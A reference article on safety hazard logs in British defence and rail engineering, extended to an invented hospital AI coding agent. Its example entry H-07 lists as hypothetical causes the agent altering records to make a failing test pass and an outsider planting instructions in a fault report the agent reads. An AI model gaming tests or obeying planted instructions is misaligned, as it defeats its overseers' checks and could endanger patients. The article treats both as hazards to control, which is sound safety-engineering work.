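# Hazard logs for systems whose capabilities change after release

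## What is a hazard log?

A hazard log is a running record of what could go wrong with a system, what engineers did about each possibility, and why someone accepted the risk that remained. British defence and rail engineers keep hazard logs for warships, weapons, trains and signalling, from the first design ideas until the system goes out of use. Engineers developed the practice for machines whose makers know the design and control the changes to it. AI models are a harder case because their abilities can grow after release, and it is an open question whether hazard logs can work for them.

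The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure for the ministry's own project teams, suggests a log in five parts. The first gives the system's unique identifier, its scope of use, its safety requirements and the scales the project uses to grade severity and probability. The second lists possible accidents, and the third lists the hazards that could cause them, each with a reference number, a description and any action still due. The fourth briefly states the system's current class of risk. The fifth, the journal, records changes to the log itself. The ministry concedes that some people find the name "hazard log" misleading, because so much of the content is about accidents, controls and the reasons for accepting risk.

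The log's main reader is the project safety committee, which regularly reviews the outstanding items. Project staff also consult it, and auditors, assessors and regulators may inspect it. The ministry wants one administrator to add, edit and close entries, with read-only access for everyone else. Abbott Risk Consulting's *international Engineering Safety Management Good Practice Handbook* (2022), a guide for railway projects, lists much the same readers. It adds that people who have work to do on a hazard but no access to the log should get a periodic extract. The ministry warns its teams that the log could come up in legal proceedings, and gives that as a reason to keep it accurate, attributable and complete.

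### The terms

Some old stations are built on curves, so a straight carriage stops with a gap between its door and the platform edge. This everyday example can illustrate all the basic terms. In *International Engineering Safety Management*, Cheeseman and Davis (2013) use such stepping distances to show how engineers handle a hazard they cannot sensibly remove.

A hazard is a state or behaviour of a system that could lead to an accident, which is an unintended event, or series of events, that causes harm. The gap between a train and the platform is a hazard even when nobody falls into it. If a passenger steps short and breaks a leg, that is an accident.

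The accident sequence is the series of events that ends in the accident. For example, the lamp over the platform has failed, the train stops with its middle door at the widest part of the gap, the crowd pushes, and a passenger looking at her phone misjudges the step. Abbott Risk Consulting stresses that many hazards never lead to an accident. Some other event may have to happen first, or a barrier may have to fail. A barrier is anything put in place to stop the sequence, such as the lamp.

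Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. A gap that bruises ten people a year and a gap that kills one person in fifty years are the same kind of hazard but pose quite different risks.

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the British test of whether a risk has been reduced far enough. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), a risk meets the test when the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and any loss of defence capability counts as a cost. Cheeseman and Davis point out that removing the gaps at the old station would cost a great deal, and that the most effective control would be to close the station, which nobody would accept. Lighting, painted warnings and announcements are cheap, so a railway that left them out would have trouble claiming that its risk was ALARP. The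 2023 issue of the standard sets an upper limit on the test by classing some risks as intolerable, and these must be reduced whatever the cost.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For the station, the argument might be that these trains are no more dangerous here than at a similar station with a good record, provided that passengers know about the step and the lamps and warnings work. The argument depends on each of these details. If the operator brings in a fleet with narrower carriages, the gap widens and the argument no longer holds, even though the platform hasn't changed.

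### Log, report and safety case

A hazard log covers what could conceivably happen, whereas the accident book that station staff also keep contains only what has happened. The Ministry of Defence's procedure is explicit that experience alone does not determine what goes in the log. The platform gap at a station due to open next year, for example, belongs in the log now. A blank accident book is poor evidence about a hazard that causes an accident only once in decades. The ministry does expect someone to update the log after an incident, meaning an event that could have become an accident but did not. It also expects an update when the design, procedures or operating environment change, or when there is new information about a hazard already in the log.

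A hazard log and a safety case cover the same hazards and controls, but the log is a set of entries recording where each hazard stands, while the safety case is an argument that the whole system is safe. The Ministry of Defence, in its guidance on safety cases, describes the case as bringing together all of a project's safety information to form arguments, and its hazard log procedure makes the log the primary source for those arguments. A list of hazards and their treatments does not by itself amount to a claim that the system is safe, so someone has to make that claim and defend it. Without a proper log, auditors could not trace the claims in a safety case back to a particular hazard, decision and date.

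If an entry wrongly records a control as working, the safety case that relies on it will contain the same mistake. This is partly why the ministry wants regular reviews of the log. Reviewers check both the hazards and whether the arguments in the safety case still hold.

The log can change at any time, which makes it awkward to approve or audit, so projects issue a Hazard Log Report, a snapshot of the log on a given date. The safety committee reviews the report, and an independent auditor may do so too. The ministry expects these reports to show which hazards could lead to which accidents and which controls apply to each, and to separate controls already in place from those only being considered or planned. Without that distinction, a reader could mistake a planned control for an existing one. Similarly, a Safety Case Report summarises the safety case's argument at a particular time.

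A report accurately records what the project believed on the day of issue. This is useful to an investigator, but much less so to an operator, who needs the log to see whether a hazard is under control today. The journal keeps a full change history, so anyone can work out how the log differs from the last report.

### Where the practice comes from

Defence Standard 00-56 first appeared as an interim issue on 5 April 1991. Its title limited it to the "Computer and Programmable Electronic System Elements of Defence Equipment", as cited by Hales in *Defence Standard 00-56* (*Journal of Naval Engineering*, December 1994). Issue 2, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, replaced it in December 1996, and its title did not mention computers. A third issue, also interim, followed on 17 December 2004. Issue 4, published on 1 June 2007, was not interim and made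 the hazard log the primary means of tracing how a contractor had managed risk.

Part 1 of Def Stan 00-056 (formerly 00-56) Issue 8, dated 14 October 2023, replaced Issue 7. It defines a hazard log in the same words as the 2007 issue, as "the continually updated record of the hazards, accident sequences and accidents associated with a ...", followed by a sentence on risk management. The main revision changed every "should" to "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity. The definition of harm also changed. In 2007 it included damage to property and the environment, but in 2023 it covers only harm to people, so a fire that burns out an empty vehicle no longer counts as an accident. In a note on machine learning in Issue 8, the Ministry of Defence accepts that engineers may be unable to trace a safety requirement directly through to its implementation.

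Software for keeping the log arrived early. Nicholas Hales, who worked for the ministry's naval procurement arm in Bath, described two small databases. One collected the experience of earlier projects, so that a team starting on a new torpedo could see what had worried the last one. Hales says it was created because the head of a weapons safety section was about to retire, staff turned over quickly, and he foresaw that their knowledge would leave with them. The other was a hazard log. A contractor had already built one on ORACLE, but it needed more computing power than small projects could spare. The in-house version, written in dBase IV, came on two disks and took up about 2.5 megabytes.

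The core of a hazard log is a record of dangers and the reasons for accepting them. Hales gives a sample entry, made of test data, in which a faulty cam could make a weapon fire at targets indiscriminately. According to the notes, a cam in a better metal would cost too much and take too long to procure.

His system came in four versions, partly because projects could not agree on whether a hazard that several accident sequences led to should have one reference number or several. The ministry's present tool, Cassandra, and its online form, eCassandra, avoid the problem by letting each hazard link to several accidents and each accident to several hazards. Teams may use another tool only if they can show that it offers the same level of detail.

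The Yellow Book was a handbook for people introducing engineering changes to the railway. RSSB, the British rail industry's safety and standards body, published the fourth issue in 2007 as *Engineering Safety Management (The yellow Book) Fundamentals and Guidance* and withdrew it on 1 January 2012. According to *Reaching out to the world*, a paper on its successor, the Yellow Book had gone out of date and RSSB had written other guidance for the British main line, but engineers, many of them abroad, kept using the old book because they found it useful.

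The Yellow Book's successor is the international Engineering Safety Management handbook, or iESM, launched in April 2013. The working group's first chair, Robert Davis, had earlier chaired the Yellow Book's steering group. *Engineering Safety Management*, a web page from Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR, describes the new handbook as containing a lot of the older guidance. Abbott Risk Consulting, which published the May 2022 edition, explicitly acknowledges that the handbook draws on the Yellow Book.

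iESM is advice, and Cheeseman and Davis present it as such. Two weightier European documents sit alongside it. EN 50126, a railway standard from the European standards body CENELEC, is less a replacement than a survivor: Topham (2013), in *The International Engineering Safety Management Guidance*, recalls that the Yellow Book's purpose was to help engineers manage safety in line with EN 50126 and its companions. Its second part includes guidance on managing a hazard log. The other document is law. The EU's common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment, which came in after Issue 4 of the Yellow Book, requires a "hazard record", which is a hazard log by another name. The term has also caught on in project offices: James (2016), in *Project Wide Hazard Record Process*, set out the procedure for Crossrail, the new railway under London.

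### Why AI models strain it

All of these documents assume that an engineer can state which system an entry is about, and that the system stays the same until someone deliberately changes it and assesses the change. The exact version in use is its configuration. An AI model's configuration includes more than the trained model, and what the model can do may grow without any change to its weights, the numbers fixed in training. Elicitation is drawing out what a trained model can already do, through better prompts, tools, further training on a narrow task (fine-tuning) or more computation, and people can keep finding new ways to do it long after release. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and often someone other than the developer writes it. A model update is a change to the weights, instructions or safeguards of a released model, which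 may keep its old name. Suppose an engineer closes a hazard in March on the grounds that the model cannot carry out some dangerous task. By June, a scaffold written by someone else may have made the task possible without changing the weights, while the hazard is still marked closed in the log.

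## How does a hazard enter the log, and what must the entry trace to?

The first hazards enter the log before the system exists. At the Ministry of Defence, a project team starts the log by carrying out a preliminary hazard identification while it prepares the outline business case. This exercise also produces the first safety requirements and helps the team choose between design options, so a hazard found at this stage can change what the ministry buys.

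Before entering any hazards, the team needs to define the system and its boundary, choose a tool, appoint the log's administrator, and agree on the risk scale, hazard categories and status values. This comes first because the log keeps an audit trail of every change. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Log*, a guidance page in its safety toolkit, a team that enters badly defined hazards may find it very difficult to keep the records in good order later. Suppose a team enters "brake failure" as one hazard, then realises that brakes that fail to apply and brakes that apply by themselves lead to different accidents. The team has to split the entry, explain why, and correct every accident and control record linked to the old entry.

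### Where entries come from

Ireland's rail regulator, the Commission for Railway Regulation, lists these ways of finding hazards: workshops, checklists, expert knowledge, lessons from earlier work, and information about accidents and incidents. Whichever methods a project uses, the regulator expects it to cover at least the matters named in laws, regulations and guidelines.

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Standard 00-056 Part 01* (2023) sets a broader requirement for defence contractors, who must identify all hazards and potential accidents, from all credible causes, by a systematic method that they can justify. They must consider human factors, unauthorised electronic access, and both random and systematic failures. A random failure happens at an unpredictable time but at a predictable rate, as when a light bulb burns out. A systematic failure happens when certain circumstances trigger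 a hidden fault, such as a software bug, and only removing the fault eliminates it. All software failures are systematic, according to Abbott Risk Consulting's *international Engineering Safety Management Good Practice Handbook Volume 2* (2022).

Contractors must also look for harm from functions that work as intended. For example, a working ship's radar can injure a technician who is up the mast when someone switches it on. For new technology, the Ministry of Defence adds previously unseen failure modes to the hazards to consider, and suggests closer monitoring and more frequent analysis to catch them early.

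The Ministry of Defence's *SMP05. Hazard Identification and Analysis* describes hazard identification as a continual, iterative process in which new safety requirements inevitably emerge as the system evolves.

### Writing the entry

The Ministry of Defence asks for a brief description of each hazard that names the functions or components involved and the state they are in. For the platform gap, a good description would be "The gap between door sill and platform edge is wider than 200 millimetres while the doors are open", because an engineer can measure that state and do something about it. "Passengers may fall" would be a poor description because it describes an accident.

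The team then works out the accident sequences that could follow and evaluates the risk of each separately. One sequence from the platform gap ends in a bruised shin, and another ends with a child on the track as the train pulls away. The two differ so much in severity and likelihood that a single estimate for the gap would be wrong for both.

For each accident, a defence contractor must log the severity of harm and the likelihood. Where numbers are impractical, the contractor can use a justified qualitative estimate of the reasonable worst case if the Ministry of Defence has agreed to this. The contractor must also keep the assumptions, data, judgements and calculations behind the estimate so that someone else can reconstruct it. Once measures to reduce the risk are in place, the contractor estimates the risk that remains.

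The preferred measure is to eliminate the hazard, followed by substituting something less dangerous, engineering controls, procedures and other administrative controls, protective clothing, and finally monitoring. A railway could eliminate the platform gap by rebuilding the station on a straight line. Announcements about the gap are an administrative control and work only if passengers listen.

Each measure then needs an owner. The ministry's procedure has no single owner for a hazard, because the measures usually fall to different people. The prime contractor might own a design change, the training authority a topic in a maintenance course, and the user an operating procedure. The person who holds delegated authority for the project remains responsible for the risk as a whole. Abbott Risk Consulting adds that anyone named in the log against an action should know about the action and accept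 it.

Finally, the team checks whether the new hazard is linked to hazards or accident sequences already in the log. If another project is responsible for the hazard, the Ministry of Defence expects the team to pass the information to the person in charge of that project and record that it did so. Sharma, in a chapter on the structure of rail hazard logs, calls transferring hazards a crucial issue that every project faces.

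### What the fields hold

The defence and railway guidance specify much the same information but arrange it differently. The defence procedure gives accidents their own part of the log, while the railway handbook organises everything around the hazard.

| What the log records | Ministry of Defence | Abbott Risk Consulting |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unique reference; the functions or components involved and their states | Unique reference; brief description |
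| Causes | No separate field; a cross-reference to the hazard analysis | A list in the entry |
| Accidents | A separate record for each, with its severity and the hazards that can cause it | No separate record |
| Risk | Severity category, probability targets and the predicted probability of random failure | The method of estimation and, where the project estimates risk explicitly, the result |
| Measures | The action taken, with the changed design document, or the reason for taking none | Each agreed measure, with a note of whether it is in place and validated |
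| Assumptions | No separate field | Assumptions, limits of the analysis and application conditions |
| Overall risk | A short statement of the system's risk class that readers can understand on its own | No separate statement |

The first part of the defence procedure also sets out the rules for each safety integrity level, a grade that determines how rigorously engineers must develop a component. These rules matter for software because all its failures are systematic, so a predicted probability of random failure is of little use.

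The most consequential difference between the two is where they record assumptions. Abbott Risk Consulting gives the example of an electric train whose designers assume that the supply voltage will stay within certain limits. Someone has to confirm that this is true when the train enters service and remains true for the rest of the train's life. In the railway log, the assumption appears beside the hazard that depends on it. Defence contractors must record their assumptions in the information set, the much larger body of data from design and analysis, so a reader of the log may have to follow a reference to learn what an estimate depends on.

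The handbook also suggests recording measures that the project rejected. This may be legally necessary in some countries, where a company may have to show why it did not do more.

The first item in the Commission for Railway Regulation's hazard record checklist covers the record's title, identification number, revision history, author, organisation and signatures. The Commission names the second volume of the Yellow Book as a source for this item. It strongly recommends giving every referenced document a unique identifier and using that identifier throughout the project. Otherwise, once a project has several brake reports, readers can't tell which one an entry citing "the brake report" refers to.

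### Why the links run many to many

A hazard can lead to several accidents, an accident can follow from several hazards, and one control can act on many hazards and accidents. The platform lamp helps passengers see the gap, wet patches and suitcases. If the log listed the lamp only under the gap, an engineer who wanted to remove the lamp would find one affected hazard instead of three.

The links also affect risk calculations. Suppose a project wants a certain fatal accident to happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and three unrelated hazards can each cause it once in 20,000 years. Each hazard looks acceptable by itself, but together they cause the accident about once in 6,700 years, which misses the target. The project would overlook this without a record that links all three hazards to the same accident.

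Cassandra, the Ministry of Defence's hazard log tool, is built around these links. In the *Cassandra Guide*, hazards, causes, accidents, controls and references each have a symbol, and the colour of an accident's symbol depends on its risk after controls are applied. The ministry considers a paper log too cumbersome for most defence systems because it grows large and is laborious to maintain.

A contractor's Hazard Log Report has to show the same connections, which under the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Standard 00-056 Part 02* (2023) include the causes of each hazard. The report must also give the system's identifier and version, and it can cover several versions only if it is clear which information belongs to which. The ministry also warns that a contractor's report may cover only some of the accidents possible in the complete system, so the actual risk class may be higher than the one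 reported.

### Tracing in both directions

A safety requirement states what the system must or must not do to control a hazard. For the platform gap, a requirement might be that the lamps light the platform edge to a certain brightness. A reader can trace forwards from the gap to this requirement, the choice of lamp, and the measurement taken on the platform at night, or backwards from the lamp to find out why it is there.

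The Ministry of Defence requires records that trace every safety requirement to its source and back. The contractor must show that the requirements are complete and consistent as a set, that each one is correct and unambiguous, and that the system meets each one. Where it cannot show that the system meets a requirement, it should highlight and justify the shortfall. The log must contain or reference all this evidence. The ministry explains that a lost or imprecise trace can seriously undermine the validity of the hazard log, and with it the safety case.

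Tracing forward from hazards to measures exposes hazards that have no working measure, and tracing backward from requirements to hazards can expose hazards that are missing from the log. A requirement may come from a law or a policy, but the ministry also wants every requirement to trace back to a hazard of the system as a whole. If one does not, the contractor may need to return to the hazard analysis to look for a hazard it missed. For example, a train might have a requirement, copied from an older design, that the doors stay locked while it is moving, but no log entry about doors opening at speed. The requirement makes sense, so the log is probably incomplete.

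A backward trace also protects a measure from people who don't know its purpose. A maintenance manager who sees an expensive lamp at an odd height may want to replace it with a cheaper one. The trace leads the manager to the gap and to the brightness the replacement must provide.

### An invented entry: H-07

The hospital, the system and all the figures in the example entry below are invented. The system is an AI coding agent, a language model that can edit programs and run commands. It repairs faults in the software that a hospital pharmacy uses to order medicines. "Live" data, also called production data, are the records that pharmacists are using. The example is set in a hospital because the 2023 standard counts only harm to people, so a shop's corrupted sales records, for instance, would not qualify.

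| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and title | H-07: AI coding agent alters production data that it was not asked to touch |
| Configuration | Model version 3.1; scaffold version 1.8; code editor, test runner and command line; two hours of computing per repair; safeguards M-21 to M-24 |
| Description | During a repair, the agent changes or deletes live pharmacy records that have nothing to do with the repair |
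| Causes | C-11: the agent's account has a password that lets it write to the live database. C-12: a script that the agent wrote for test data goes out with a software release and runs on live data. C-13: the agent alters records to make a failing software test pass. C-14: an outsider hides instructions in a fault report that the agent reads |
| Linked accidents | A-02: a patient receives a fatal dose. A-05: a patient misses a vital medicine |
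| Accident sequences | A-02: the agent raises a dose limit; a doctor mistypes a dose; the system gives no warning; the pharmacist relies on the system; a nurse gives the dose. A-05: the agent deletes an order; the ward assumes that the medicine is on its way; nobody checks until the next day |
| Risk estimate | Qualitative, by four reviewers on 2 April, because no failure rate was available. A-02: one death; occasional without the measures, improbable with them. A-05: serious injury; occasional without the measures, remote with them |
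| Requirements and measures | SR-31, the agent must have no means of writing to live data. M-21: it works on a copy, and its account has no password for the live database. Owner: infrastructure manager. In place |
| | SR-32, no script may change live data without approval. M-22: a named engineer reads each script before release. Owner: head of pharmacy software. In place |
| | SR-33, the agent must keep its changes within the assigned repair. M-23: the supplier's training and the hospital's written instructions to the model. Owners: supplier and head of pharmacy software. In place |
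| | SR-34, staff must be able to restore altered records within an hour. M-24: frequent backups. Owner: database administrator. In place |
| | SR-35, staff must learn of any change to a dose limit within five minutes. M-25: an automatic alarm. Owner: database administrator. Planned |
| Evidence | E-40 for SR-31: account settings, and the record of a trial on 12 March in which the live database refused the agent's command. E-41 for SR-32: approval records for 50 releases. E-42 for SR-33: 600 test repairs on a dummy system, with no change outside the assigned repair. E-43 for SR-34: a drill in which staff restored the records in 41 minutes. SR-35: none yet |
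| Assumptions | AS-09: nobody gives the agent more tools or passwords. AS-10: engineers have time to read every script properly. AS-11: the test repairs resemble the real ones. AS-12: the model, scaffold and computing budget stay as they were in the tests |
| Rejected measure | Giving the agent no data at all. It could not reproduce the faults that it has to repair |
| Cross-check | H-03, an engineer's own script alters live data by mistake: shares A-02, A-05, M-22, M-24 and M-25 |
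| Status and action | Open. The database administrator is to install the alarm (M-25) by 30 June |

The cross-check is useful here because the hospital had already logged a hazard about its own engineers' scripts. If the hospital stopped taking frequent backups, the links would lead to both H-03 and H-07. The entry marks the alarm as planned, so nobody should count it as protection yet.

The trace for SR-31 is complete, running from the hazard to the requirement, then to the settings of a particular account, and then to a refused command on a particular date. An auditor could check the settings. An engineer who wonders why the agent's account has no password can also follow the trace back to H-07 and read what might happen if someone added one.

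### When the trace ends at the trained model

SR-33 is harder to trace. In an ordinary program, a requirement to stay within the assigned repair would lead to code that a reviewer could check for mistakes, perhaps a function that compares each command with a list of permitted records. A trained model has no such function. Its behaviour comes from a very large number of weights that training adjusted together, so the trace goes from the hazard to the requirement and then to a statement that the supplier trained the model and the hospital tested it.

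The Ministry of Defence deals with this difficulty in two notes to the 2023 standard. Under the note on safety requirements, a contractor that cannot trace a requirement into the implementation must preserve the intent of the detailed requirement and explain its approach in the safety management plan. The note on traceability requires alternative arguments about how the system meets its requirements, so that the hazard log remains valid. Neither note includes guidance on what a good alternative argument would contain, although the ministry refers contractors to Def Stan 00-055, its standard for programmable equipment.

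Without a trace into the implementation, no engineer can find and correct a faulty line of code when the agent violates SR-33. The supplier can train the model further, or the hospital can rewrite its instructions, but either change may alter the agent's behaviour on other tasks. Engineers can often show from the design of ordinary software that a repair to one part won't affect another. They can't do this for the model, so the safe course is to repeat the tests for every requirement that depends on its behaviour.

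The backward check for missing hazards is also weaker. A reviewer who finds an unexplained routine in an ordinary program can ask which requirement it serves. The model's ability to write a command that empties a database came from its general training, not from any hospital requirement. Nobody will find this ability by reading the weights, so the hospital can discover it only by testing for it or seeing the agent use it.

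The argument for SR-33 therefore depends heavily on the 600 test repairs. If each repair has a chance *p* of making an unwanted change, and the repairs are independent, the chance of 600 clean results is (1 − *p*)^600. This is still 5% when *p* is about 0.5%, so by the usual 95% standard the tests cannot rule out one unwanted change in every 200 repairs. If the agent makes 200 repairs a week, that could mean one unwanted change a week. The calculation also assumes (AS-11) that the test repairs resemble the real ones. Reviewers of ordinary software can't test every possible input either, but they can read the code to judge whether the untested cases are likely to behave like the tested ones.

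The best alternative argument for H-07 relies on access permissions rather than on the model. If the agent's account cannot write to the live database, SR-31 holds whatever commands the model produces, and an auditor can verify this without understanding the model. The hospital could then treat SR-33 as a second line of defence and give it little weight in the risk estimate. This argument covers the agent's direct access to the data, but not the scripts that it writes and people release. The protection against a harmful script is an engineer who reads each one, which assumes that the engineer has time to do so.

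The evidence may also be hard to preserve. The ministry requires contractors to keep enough information for others to review and repeat the safety-relevant design and analysis work, and warns that this is particularly difficult with large, fast-changing data sets, such as those in machine learning. In the invented case, the hospital can keep the results of its 600 test repairs indefinitely, but it can repeat the repairs only while the supplier still offers version 3.1.

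## What does it take to close a hazard?

H-07 is open because one of its five measures, the alarm on dose limits, is still only planned. If the database administrator installs it on time, whether the hospital may then close the hazard depends on the test it follows. British railway engineers ask whether the agreed work is finished. The Ministry of Defence also wants a final argument that the risk is ALARP. American defence programmes need an official with enough authority to accept the risk.

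### Finished work or a final argument

Abbott Risk Consulting uses four statuses for railway hazards. A hazard is open until people agree how to close it, resolved when they have agreed on the action but not finished it, and closed when the action is complete. It is cancelled if it turns out not to be a hazard, or if another entry fully covers it. Every open or resolved hazard must have an action that moves it towards closure.

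This test depends on how well the action is worded. If the action for the platform gap is "install lamps", the railway can finish it before anyone has measured the light at the platform edge. A careful reader therefore also checks the log to see whether the railway has validated the measure.

The handbook allows "conditionally closed" as another name for a hazard whose agreed actions are unfinished. "Resolved" is safer, because someone counting closed hazards could easily include a hazard on a platform that has no lamps yet.

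Ministry of Defence best practice is to keep a hazard open, and its ALARP argument provisional, until someone confirms that every measure is satisfactorily complete. The ministry gives the example of a measure that depends on an operating procedure. Engineers may identify the hazard early in the design, long before anyone writes the procedure, and the hazard stays open all that time. On the railway, it would count as resolved during that period, but not closed.

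The main difference is in what the project must write down at the end. The ministry wants a formal closure that refers to the evidence and gives the ALARP justification. It also lets each team define its own status values, so "closed" can mean different things in different ships' logs.

The ministry does not let teams delete hazards from the log. A hazard that no longer matters stays there, marked "out of scope" or "not considered credible", with the justification. Otherwise a later engineer couldn't tell whether the team had dismissed the hazard or never thought of it.

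### Declaring ALARP before the work is done

The ministry does not want equipment declared operational, or used in a trial where it could be dangerous, until someone has formally declared its risks ALARP. This can conflict with the rule that the ALARP argument stays provisional until all the measures are complete. Suppose soldiers urgently need a new vehicle, but it can roll over on steep slopes, and the driving course that teaches them to avoid this won't be ready for six months.

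In such exceptional military cases, the ministry allows an ALARP declaration while measures are still outstanding. It says teams must follow strict guidelines, but the hazard log procedure does not include them. The argument for the exception is that going without the vehicle for six months may also lead to deaths. But once the declaration is made, there may be little pressure to finish the course.

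The exception applies to the declaration but not to the hazard's status, so the rollover hazard should stay open, with the driving course shown as planned, even though the vehicle is in use and its risk has been declared ALARP.

### An official accepts the risk

In the United States, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) sets the minimum safety work for defence programmes. Change 1 amended it on 27 September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1 Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The 2012 text does not include "closed" among its 49 defined terms. Programmes must keep a hazard tracking system, or hazard log, in which each hazard has a status. The decisive step is risk acceptance, which the appropriate authority must give before a programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard.

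The appropriate authority depends on the size of the risk. The programme gives each possible accident one of four severity categories and one of six probability levels, and a matrix converts the pair into a risk level.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
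| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

An accident that could kill someone counts as catastrophic, so its risk never falls below Medium unless the programme eliminates the hazard. Under the policy in force when the department issued the 2012 text, a programme manager could accept Low and Medium risks. A Serious risk needed acceptance by a more senior official, who oversees several programmes, and a High risk by the head of acquisition for that branch of the armed forces. A user representative equal in rank to the person accepting the risk must also agree to any Serious or High risk.

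This test makes a particular person answer for the decision, but the risk estimate determines who that person is. If a programme rates a fatal accident "improbable" when "occasional" would be more accurate, the manager can sign for a risk that should have gone two levels higher. Signing doesn't make the estimate more accurate, so the department also requires programmes to check, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection, that each chosen measure is in place and works.

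The programme must also hand over a description of the system's configuration with the acceptance decision, and the government keeps it for the life of the system. The department defines "event risk" as the risk from a hazard in a specified hardware and software configuration during a particular event, such as a test or a demonstration, so an official who accepts the risk of a prototype on a test range has not accepted the risk of the production model in a city. After the system enters service, the programme must maintain the tracking system and consider changes to users, software and missions, according to the standard as quoted by AcqNotes, a reference site on American defence procurement.

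### Who closes the entry and who checks it

The Ministry of Defence's log administrator makes every change of status and reports to either the contractor's project safety engineer or the ministry's safety manager, depending on who runs the log at the time. The administrator may not be competent to judge a brake or a radar, and the person with delegated authority decides whether the risk is acceptable. The journal refers to the safety committee's minutes, so an auditor can find out who discussed the hazard.

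Abbott Risk Consulting asks each project to define who may change the log, and to have people with no part in the safety work review it. The reviews include safety audits, which check whether the project is following its safety plans, and independent assessments, which check whether the system meets its safety requirements. At the old station, an auditor would ask whether the railway held its planned lamp review, and an assessor would ask whether the lamps are bright enough.

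How much an assessor looks at depends on how the project controls risk. If it relies entirely on established standards, the assessor checks that the standards cover the risk and that the engineers applied them correctly. The assessor must be competent enough to have done the work, and the record of the check may be just a second signature on a drawing. On other projects, an independent safety assessor examines the safety work as a whole and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Both kinds of reviewer need the documents that the log cites, because a review based only on a list of closed hazards is not much use.

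### From entry to closure at Crossrail

Crossrail kept one hazard record for all the contractors who designed and built its railway. James divides a hazard's path through the record into seven stages. In an invented example, the contractor for a station's ventilation realises that smoke from a burning train could fill a platform if a fan fails.

The contractor gathers the details (stage 1) and enters the hazard in the record with the status "new" (stage 2). The entry includes scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and severity, as if there were no controls. Crossrail's system safety manager then checks that the entry describes a valid hazard, that nobody has already entered it, and that it belongs to this contractor (stage 3). If so, the manager changes the status to "open". Otherwise the hazard becomes "duplicated", "transferred" or "closed", and closing it at this stage requires a justification.

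Next, the contractor proposes controls (stage 4), such as a second fan or a monthly inspection by the future operator. Each new action has an owner and may have a due date, which the database marks in orange during the final week and in red once it has passed. The contractor then scores the risk again with the controls included.

Crossrail splits "resolved" into five steps: design, installation, energisation, dynamic testing and trial running (stage 5). Some contractors need only a few of them. If a contractor's evidence for the design step is drawings with two fans, its evidence for installation has to show that both fans are there. The contractor requests approval for each step, and only Crossrail can grant it. Once Crossrail accepts the evidence for a step, that evidence becomes read-only.

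The contractor may ask for closure when it has implemented every control within its power and other organisations have accepted the rest (stage 6). It must state whether it judged the risk acceptable by following a code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one, or by estimating the risk explicitly. If it used an explicit estimate, it must also state that the risk is tolerable and ALARP. It must declare any departures from the safety requirements. For the monthly fan inspection, the contractor needs evidence that the future operator has agreed to do it. Requiring this agreement also helps prevent designers from leaving operators with more work than they can manage.

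If the evidence is satisfactory, the system safety manager closes the hazard (stage 7). The Hazard Review Panel settles any dispute about closure and decides what to do if a risk is still intolerable after all the measures.

The contractor can't close its own hazard, and Crossrail sees the evidence several times before closure. The final status is less informative than this process because "closed" could apply to the smoke hazard, to an entry that was never valid, or to a hazard that a redesign had removed. The number of closed hazards therefore doesn't show how many the project had controlled. To know that, a reader needs the ground of closure, which is the reason recorded in the log for closing each hazard.

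### Seven grounds of closure

The list below gives seven grounds for closing a hazard. The grouping is this reference's own, but several of the terms come from the ministry, Crossrail and the American standard. The list includes "duplicated" and "transferred" because they also end a project's work on an entry, although Crossrail treats them as separate statuses. Most of the examples come from the old station with the curved platform.

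| Ground | Example | Fact that the closure depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated | The railway rebuilds the platform on a straight line | The dangerous gap cannot occur with the trains and track in use |
| Controlled | Lamps and announcements help passengers to see the gap | The measures work, and staff keep them in use |
| Risk accepted | A director accepts that a few passengers a year will bruise a shin | Accidents are no more frequent or severe than the estimate that the director saw |
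| Not credible | A ship hits a station far from any water | Nothing in or around the system can cause the accident |
| Out of scope | A passenger trips in a car park that belongs to the council | The danger lies outside the system's boundary, and the boundary is still correct |
| Duplicate | Two contractors enter the same gap | The remaining entry covers every cause and accident in the duplicate |
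| Transferred | The train operator takes over the announcements | The operator has accepted the job and is doing it |

Elimination is the strongest ground for closing a hazard, so projects may be tempted to claim it too easily. The Department of Defense allows the "eliminated" level only when the accident can no longer occur, and does not accept training, warnings or protective equipment as ways to reach it. For example, painting a yellow line beside a gap does not eliminate the hazard, because the line is only a warning.

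Closing a hazard often takes both controls and a person's acceptance of the remaining risk, because controls usually don't remove all of it. The log should record the controls and the acceptance separately. If the lamps fail, the hazard is no longer controlled, and the director's acceptance is also in doubt because the director assumed the lamps would work. But a rise in passenger numbers may undermine the acceptance even if every lamp still works.

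Closing a hazard as a duplicate or transfer works only if the hazard is still managed elsewhere. If someone merges the gap into another contractor's entry, and that contractor later closes its entry as out of scope, the railway has two closed records and nobody managing the gap. Similarly, Abbott Risk Consulting does not treat an application condition as closed until the recipient has understood it and accepted responsibility.

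Marking a hazard "not credible" requires particularly good evidence because it means the hazard cannot happen. A map can show that no ship will reach an inland station. For H-07, the evidence would have to show that the agent cannot or will not produce a harmful script, and no map or drawing of a trained model can show this.

### Closing H-07

In the invented hospital, the database administrator installs the alarm on 24 June. Two days later, a trial change to a dose limit sets it off, and staff receive the message after 70 seconds. All five measures are now in place, so the hospital's safety manager asks to close H-07. An engineer from another hospital, who had no part in the project, assesses the evidence.

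The manager proposes two grounds for closing the hazard. The first is that it is controlled, because the agent has no write access to production data. The second is that a script written by the agent could not credibly alter live records, because the hospital ran the result of each test repair on a dummy database and nothing changed outside the assigned repair.

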